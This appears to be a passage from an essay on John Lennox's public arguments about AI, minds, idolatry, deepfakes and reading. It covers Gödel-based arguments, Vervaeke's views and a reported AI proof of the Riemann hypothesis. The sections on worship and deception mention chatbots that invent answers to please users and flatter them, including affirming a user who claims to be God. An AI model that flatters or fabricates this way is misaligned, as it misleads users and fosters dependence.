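The standard objection is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if S is consistent, and a machine can prove that too. To do better than the machine, a person has to know that S is consistent. That may be possible for a simple system. But if S describes everything the person's own mind can prove, the person has to know that their own reasoning contains no contradiction. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. So people could be machines and be as unable as any other machine to establish their own G.

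Lucas replied that human contradictions are mistakes, which people correct when they notice them. He added that an inconsistent machine could prove anything, whereas people don't believe just anything. He also suggested that we have to assume we are consistent in order to think. But having to assume something doesn't make it true, and a contradiction could be too well hidden for anyone to notice or use. Paul Benacerraf raised a different objection, that the rules of the human mind might be so complicated that nobody could ever write down the sentence G for them. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help, which would make the task easier but doesn't show that it is possible.

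Norvig, whom Lennox cites in support of his view of simulation, rejects the argument. In a passage quoted in the online encyclopedia article *Penrose–Lucas argument*, he and Russell wrote that it rests on an "appeal to intuition" about superhuman mathematical insight. In the Institute of Art and Ideas' *Gödel and the nature of the mind*, the logician Wesley Wrigley also denies that the theorems show the mind is not a computer. The philosopher Peter Koellner points out that even Gödel did not claim that they did.

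In 2025 Lennox told Premier Unbelievable? that the argument is "highly controversial", which is a fairer description than the one he gave Marusca. He still gave it as a reason to think that machines may never replicate what the human mind can do. Lennox agreed when the host, Roger Bolton, concluded that a machine would never be able to do everything people do.

### Borrowed judgment

The other guest on that programme, which Premier (2025) released on 17 July, was John Vervaeke. Bolton wanted a wide-ranging dialogue rather than a debate, and on machine minds there was little to debate. When Lennox said that the vocabulary leads ordinary people to think machines are nearly conscious "when they're absolutely not", Vervaeke totally agreed. (The transcript also credits Vervaeke with remarks on consciousness and free will during a break, which seem to be clips of other speakers.)

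Vervaeke's reasons come from cognitive science and don't involve God. He thinks the core of intelligence is the ability to ignore nearly everything. At any moment there is far too much that a person could notice, remember or infer, and an intelligent person reliably picks out the little that matters. In his view, language models have no such ability of their own and depend on people, who decided what was worth writing down and linking on the internet, assembled the training data, and rated the models' answers. This is why he calls the models "parasitic zombies" and thinks they do nothing to help explain the intelligence of an octopus or a chimpanzee.

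Vervaeke suspects that a real sense of relevance requires a body. A living thing has to keep making itself out of what it takes in, so some information matters to it more than the rest. This gives him a specific account of what the machines are missing, which Lennox's argument lacks. It also means that someone could try to supply what is missing. Vervaeke said that building artificial life would be a very different and dangerous project, but he declined to call it impossible.

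The claim about borrowing is true of how the models learn, but people also learn what matters from parents and teachers, and nobody calls their judgment parasitic. A better test is whether a model can pick out what is relevant in a problem that no person has solved. Vervaeke also warned that greater intelligence would not make the machines rational, because the two are only weakly linked in humans. He added that attempts to give them reasoning and self-reflection make them "crash", with failure rates of around 67 per cent. The general warning still holds, but the models' results in mathematics the following year undermined the claim about reasoning.

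### Bartlett's mug

Two other conversations connected machine minds with the question of whether nature is all there is. In *Science, Faith, & AI*, recorded for the chemist James Tour's podcast, Lennox and Tour discussed the revised *2084* and the naturalist view of human beings, then took questions from an audience. In the World Science Festival's *Can Science Explain Everything?*, the physicist Brian Greene asked Lennox about consciousness and finding meaning in a purely physical universe.

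Steven Bartlett, an entrepreneur and former investor on the television show *Dragons' Den* who describes himself as agnostic, questioned Lennox most persistently. Lennox's website describes their episode of *The Diary of a CEO with Steven Bartlett*, released on 4 June 2026, as a conversation about what it means to be human in the age of AI. Lennox told Bartlett that "machines do not think" and only simulate intelligence. Bartlett repeatedly asked why the process matters if the output is identical, using a mug and pictures as examples. Lennox appealed to awareness and meaning, and objected to a "reductive universe".

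Appealing to awareness restates the difference between people and machines but does not explain why it should matter to someone who only wants the product. A person who wants to drink coffee has no reason to care whether the mug's maker was conscious. Meaning is a better answer, at least for pictures. Parents who keep a child's drawing on the fridge would not accept an identical one from a printer, because they value it as their child's work. Someone who needs an illustration for a leaflet may not care. Calling the question reductive does not help either, since a person can believe in minds, meaning and God and still ask what difference they make to a product.

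Lennox could have given a stronger reply. We ought to help someone who cries out in pain, but we have no such duty to a machine that produces the same cry without feeling anything. The process therefore matters even when the output is identical. But this also means we can't tell from the cry alone whether the machine feels anything, so Lennox needs some other ground for his certainty that it doesn't. He could say that other people have brains and bodies like his own and computers don't. That is a reasonable ground for doubting that computers feel anything, though it isn't proof.

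Lennox also told Bartlett that atheists struggle to explain why we should trust our reasoning if unguided material processes produced it. He thinks a thought's origin affects whether we should believe it. Origin matters much less in mathematics, because anyone can check a proof line by line, whoever or whatever wrote it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Lennox has continued to describe ChatGPT as narrow AI, and AGI as "still a pipe dream". But he defines narrow AI as a system that does one task, and ChatGPT doesn't fit that definition. Even in 2023, he told Marusca about one program that could write sports reports and school essays and had perhaps passed a medical exam. Lennox did compare language models to predictive texting, and predicting the next word could be called a single task, but by the same reasoning a novelist and a tax lawyer both do the single task of choosing words.

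By late 2026 the description was much harder to defend. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that he had found it with Claude, the company's general-purpose rival to ChatGPT. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

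AGI in Lennox's sense would do everything a human mind can do. A proof in one branch of mathematics, however hard, doesn't show that Claude can do that, so Lennox can still say that AGI has not arrived. But it is hard to defend calling AGI a "pipe dream" when systems already do so much of what he listed. His two categories also don't cover a model that is too versatile to be narrow but still fails at many things people can do.

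The proof counts most against what he said about creativity. Mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years, so Claude could not have copied the answer from its training data. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Claude had to choose which of countless possible steps were worth trying, and Vervaeke thought models could only borrow that kind of judgment. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in a conversation published by the World Science Festival, calls it delusional to deny that AI has overtaken human mathematicians as the most powerful theorem prover on earth.

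The proof shows that a machine can do mathematics at the highest level, either without consciousness or with a kind that nobody has detected. None of this shows that Claude is conscious, since a computer can confirm that a proof is correct without revealing whether its author felt anything while writing it. If Lennox is right that the machines have no awareness, then this sort of intelligence can exist without the link to consciousness that he finds in humans.

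Penrose's argument still holds as well, because it concerns what machines can do in principle. Gödel proved that every consistent system of the relevant kind leaves some statements undecided, and the Riemann hypothesis turned out not to be one of them in the system Lean used to check it. A machine could prove every famous conjecture and still be unable to prove its own G. But even if Penrose is right, the advantage he claims for people may lie in sentences that almost no working mathematician ever needs to prove, so his argument gives Lennox no reason to expect machines to fall short on the problems that mathematicians care about.

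## Warnings about worship, deception and reading, 2025 and 2026

By 2025 chatbots were part of everyday life, and hosts wanted to know what Lennox did with them. David Perell, who interviews writers about their craft, asked in August whether he used AI or thought it demonic. Lennox replied, according to the transcript from The Singju Post (2025), that nobody with a smartphone can avoid it. He finds ChatGPT useful for collecting ideas but has to check a lot of what it tells him, because it may invent things "because it wants to please me". (This is an odd phrase from someone who insists that the machine has no mind.)

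Lennox told Perell that AI should be a servant rather than a master, giving the example of a pastor who watches the late film on Saturday and then gets a sermon from ChatGPT in 30 seconds. The sermon might be accurate, and Lennox thought it would be hard to fault ChatGPT's account of the Trinity. But he said the sermon would probably have little spiritual power, since a machine has no spirit. But a printed Bible has no spirit either, and Lennox believes God speaks through it. He gave a better reason earlier in the interview, when he recalled his mentor, the classicist David Gooding, saying that he studied Scripture "to get to know God". The pastor has skipped that study, as he would have if he had copied the sermon from a book.

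### Idolatry as trust

A month before the Perell interview, John Vervaeke told Premier Unbelievable? about people who do treat chatbots as masters. Soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023, he had predicted that people would form religious relationships with language models. He now gets emails every day from people who say that their chatbot is sentient and wise, that it knows them better than they know themselves, and that they follow it. He also said that psychosis brought on by chatbots was rising significantly. The emails are good evidence that such attachments exist, but they don't show how common those attachments are, because people with spiritual stories are more likely to write to a lecturer known for his work on meaning.

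The host, Roger Bolton, compared these chatbots with the idols of the Old Testament, and Lennox agreed. He said that ChatGPT is "apparently omniscient", that the internet is present everywhere, and that many of God's other traditional attributes are partly reflected in AI. He repeated the warning to Steven Bartlett in June 2026, and InternetUA's *«Бог з машини»* (2026) reported it to Ukrainian readers.

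This explanation doesn't account for the difference between chatbots and search engines. Search engines seemed to know everything, and were available everywhere, for two decades before ChatGPT, which Lennox told Perell is just a very sophisticated form of Google, but few people felt that Google understood them. Chatbots also hold a conversation, and they tend to agree with their users. In Vervaeke's example, a user announces that he has just become God, and ChatGPT calls this wonderful and asks how it is going. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, connect such flattery with developers rewarding systems for pleasing users in the short term. They cite a 2025 paper by Myra Cheng and colleagues, which found that AI that flatters people makes them more dependent on it. Such dependence is close to what Lennox means by idolatry,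 though it is not worship.

He defines idolatry by trust. He told Bolton that people in the Old Testament did not always love their idols, but they trusted them and so had to take them along. This definition covers someone who would never pray to a phone but consults it before every decision. It also seems to cover passengers who trust a pilot, so Lennox needs to explain which kinds of trust are idolatrous. His habit of checking ChatGPT's answers suggests one test, whether a person would notice and accept that the machine was wrong. Vervaeke made a similar point when he said that wisdom requires other people who can correct us, which a chatbot that congratulates its user on becoming God does not do.

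Lennox and Vervaeke disagreed about how to counter idolatry. Lennox thinks Christianity has a powerful answer to it. Vervaeke described research by a former student, which found that people in religious traditions do much better than secular people at cultivating wisdom, with no significant difference between the traditions. He concluded that communities, role models and practices account for most of this benefit, and doctrines for much less. If he is right, a Buddhist community might protect its members from chatbot worship as well as a church would. Lennox replied that doctrines matter far less to him than his personal relationship with God through Christ. His reply does not explain why people in other traditions did about as well.

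### Perell's question about being human

Perell brought up Psalm 115, which warns that people who make idols become like them, and suggested that we are making AI in the image of humans rather than of God. Lennox agreed, and compared the race for superintelligence to the Tower of Babel. He does not object to knowledge itself. He told an audience at the University of California, San Diego, that an artwork on campus, a snake-shaped path climbing from a small Garden of Eden to the library, gets Genesis wrong. He said that God forbade the tree of the knowledge of good and evil, but that ordinary knowledge filled the garden and science began there when God told Adam to name the animals.

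Perell also said that watching language models become smarter than him in many ways was "dejecting" and had made him wonder what a human being is for. Lennox answered from Genesis that God made people in his image, which he did not do even for the stars. This is a good answer for those who accept it, because a person's worth does not then depend on being cleverer than everything else. But it also means Lennox has less at stake in the dispute over machine minds than he often implies, because if God gave people their worth, a machine that really could think would not take it away.

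His case for alarm was weaker. He reported asking the investor Peter Thiel, after a lecture, whether technology was moving towards totalitarian surveillance and whether the Bible contained a parallel that made this more credible. Thiel said yes to both. Lennox had also asked an unnamed "leading player" whether AI developers were hiding something, and the man thought they might be but could not say what. Thiel's agreement is not evidence about Revelation, and the second conversation is only a rumour.

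### "Lennox Logic"

Lennox had told Perell that deepfakes worried him, and in 2026 he discovered one of himself. He described it by video link to Christian broadcasters in London, in an interview with Justin Brierley published as CBC's *Communicating Truth in an Age of AI and Deception*. A missionary with a strong theological background had enjoyed one of Lennox's talks so much that he wrote to him about publishing it as a booklet in another language. Lennox had never heard of the talk. He looked it up and found "Lennox Logic", a site with a fake image of him and a series of AI-generated talks. The site already had more than 7,000 followers.

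The fake was clumsy, and Lennox thought that anyone who knew him would have spotted it. It still fooled the missionary and at least one other person who wrote to him. The part he watched included things he would never have said and went into Middle Eastern politics. He got the site taken down, but two more like it appeared almost immediately, and Google removed those as well.

The missionary's plan would have made matters worse, because a printed booklet in another language would have looked more respectable than the site, its readers would probably not have noticed that the voice was wrong, and Google could not have taken it down. He avoided this by writing to Lennox first.

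Lennox said that the fake had deceived "even the elect", a phrase from Jesus's warning about false messiahs and false prophets. He told the broadcasters that Jesus had named deception as the main thing that would increase before his return, and that Paul and the book of Revelation give the same warning. He did not mention the closest biblical parallel, in Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians, where Paul tells his readers not to be alarmed by a letter that claims to come from him. Impersonating a trusted teacher was therefore already a problem in the first century. AI has made this kind of fraud much cheaper and easier to repeat, but Christians have always faced it, so it is poor evidence that the end is near.

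He also called AI the greatest spreader of deception that we know, and said that "hallucinate" was a polite word for telling lies. By his own account of machines, a chatbot can't lie, because lying requires an intent to deceive. Whoever was behind "Lennox Logic" had that intent, but a chatbot that invents a reference does not. This matters in practice because careful users can catch an invented reference by checking it, but stopping an impostor also requires a company willing to remove the fakes.

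### Ten minutes a day

In the same interview, Lennox said that a recent study from MIT and Oxford had found that ten minutes of AI use a day is "undoing our capacity to think straight". He almost certainly meant the paper by Liu and colleagues, who work at those universities and three American ones. Cramer (2026) had already reported the research under a headline close to Lennox's wording, *Cognitive scientists found using AI for just 10 minutes impairs brain performance*. The words "a day" appear to be Lennox's own addition, and they change the meaning, because the researchers did not follow anyone from one day to the next.

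They ran three randomised experiments, each about 15 minutes long, with 1,222 people in total. In the first, everyone was given 15 fraction problems. One group could consult GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning, and both groups did the last three problems unaided. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

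This experiment had a flaw. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with the AI could copy enough answers to stay in. The second experiment therefore tested everybody before the AI appeared. It also gave the control group a sidebar, containing solutions they had already seen, and took that away too. The third used reading comprehension questions. The results for the final three questions were:

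| Experiment | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The improved design shrank the gap in correct answers from 17 points to six, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. How people used the AI seems to matter a good deal. In the second experiment, those who mostly asked it for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. But the participants chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

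So Lennox was right that a short session can leave people doing worse on their own, but the study does not show that AI is undoing people's ability to think. Participants took the test immediately, so the effect might have gone by the next day. Some may have done worse because they were annoyed at losing a helper that had been giving them the answers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how long the effect lasts or whether it builds up, though they share Lennox's fear about what years of daily use might do. Two other studies they cite support his argument better. One found that high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, although a version designed as a tutor did less harm. The other found lasting losses among undergraduates after AI-assisted coursework.

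### Reading and the Bible

In September 2026, Lennox told the Sing! conference, a gathering in Tennessee led by the hymn writers Keith and Kristyn Getty, that language models were causing a "rapid decline in reading", particularly among the young. He was speaking with Wes Huff, a fellow apologist. Klett reported the conversation in *AI could become a ‘very dangerous master’, warns John Lennox*. Lennox said that young people ask why they should read when AI answers at once. He said that if they stop reading, they will also stop reading Scripture, which would leave them in "spiritual starvation" and the church defenceless.

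American teenagers were reading less for pleasure years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so language models can't have started the decline Lennox attributes to them, though they may be speeding it up. Lennox himself has often blamed social media. He told Premier Unbelievable? that it was like a narcotic for the young, and he recommended Jonathan Haidt's *The Anxious Generation* to the broadcasters in London. Phones and social media could explain much of the decline. The reading experiment by Liu and colleagues doesn't settle the matter, because it tested how well people understood set passages, not whether they choose to read books. To support Lennox's claim, researchers would need to show that young people who take up chatbots go on to read less than similar young people who don't.

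He also overstated the danger to the church, since for most of Christian history most believers could not read and instead heard the Bible read aloud. Huff had a more specific worry, that AI might become a "new intermediary" between ordinary people and the Bible. The conference marked 500 years since William Tyndale's English New Testament, which let ordinary people read the text for themselves. Someone who reads only a chatbot's summary of Romans relies on the chatbot to select what matters, even if they own a Bible.

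Both men also saw benefits. Lennox repeated his comparison of AI to a knife and praised its use by Bible translators working on difficult languages, as he had in London, where he named Wycliffe Bible Translators. That is a good example of AI as a servant, provided that people who know the language check the drafts, because readers usually can't compare a translation with the Greek and wouldn't notice an invented phrase.

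### Work

Lennox says less about jobs than about worship or surveillance. Bolton suggested to him and Vervaeke that a young person might train for years as a lawyer or accountant and then find that firms had stopped hiring graduates because of AI. Lennox agreed that jobs were "a very big problem for many people", but immediately turned to the surveillance state, which he found very alarming.

The usual advice to retrain was no use to the African seminar audience Lennox had mentioned in Houston, who lacked the schools for it. Bolton's graduates have the education but lack a first job, so more schools would do little for them. Lennox has not proposed a remedy that would help either group. His answer to Perell applies here because people made in God's image keep their worth when they lose their work, though they still need an income.

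### From debate to conversation

With the Bartlett interview, Lennox took these warnings well beyond his usual audience. The interview passed two million YouTube views within four weeks, on a channel with more than 17 million subscribers, according to Evangelicals Now's *John Lennox & Steven Bartlett* (2026). Christian outlets gave it plenty of coverage. Mbah, in *Diary of a CEO's Steven Bartlett and John Lennox discuss AI*, highlighted Lennox's fear of a "colossal power grab" as AI develops, and Foley (2026) opened *5 highlights from John Lennox on 'Diary of a CEO'* with Lennox's alarm about the technology.

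Bartlett's response was more about faith than AI. He wrote on social media that he hadn't felt pushed towards an answer, and during the interview he remarked on a calm he had noticed in Lennox and other Christian thinkers. In September, Lid (2026) told Norwegian readers in *Kjent eks-ateist har begynt å be* that Bartlett had begun to pray. But Bartlett had spent the year exploring Christianity in front of millions of listeners, so it is hard to tell how much his conversation with Lennox contributed.

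Lennox now tries not to make people feel pushed. He told Brierley that confrontational debates had been "okay for a time" but took a great deal of time, organisation and preparation. He has come to prefer a moderated discussion, which sets his ideas beside someone else's worldview and lets the audience decide. Even his debates could be friendly. He opened one with Peter Singer in Melbourne by recommending Singer's book on global poverty, *The Life You Can Save*, and recalls Singer telling him afterwards that no Christian had ever treated him like that.

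The change seems to have won him a better hearing, but his claims get less scrutiny when the other person already agrees with him. Bartlett, an agnostic, challenged him repeatedly. Perell, Huff and Brierley share his faith, and Brierley did not question the claim about ten minutes a day, though an opponent in a debate would have had a reason to look up the study.
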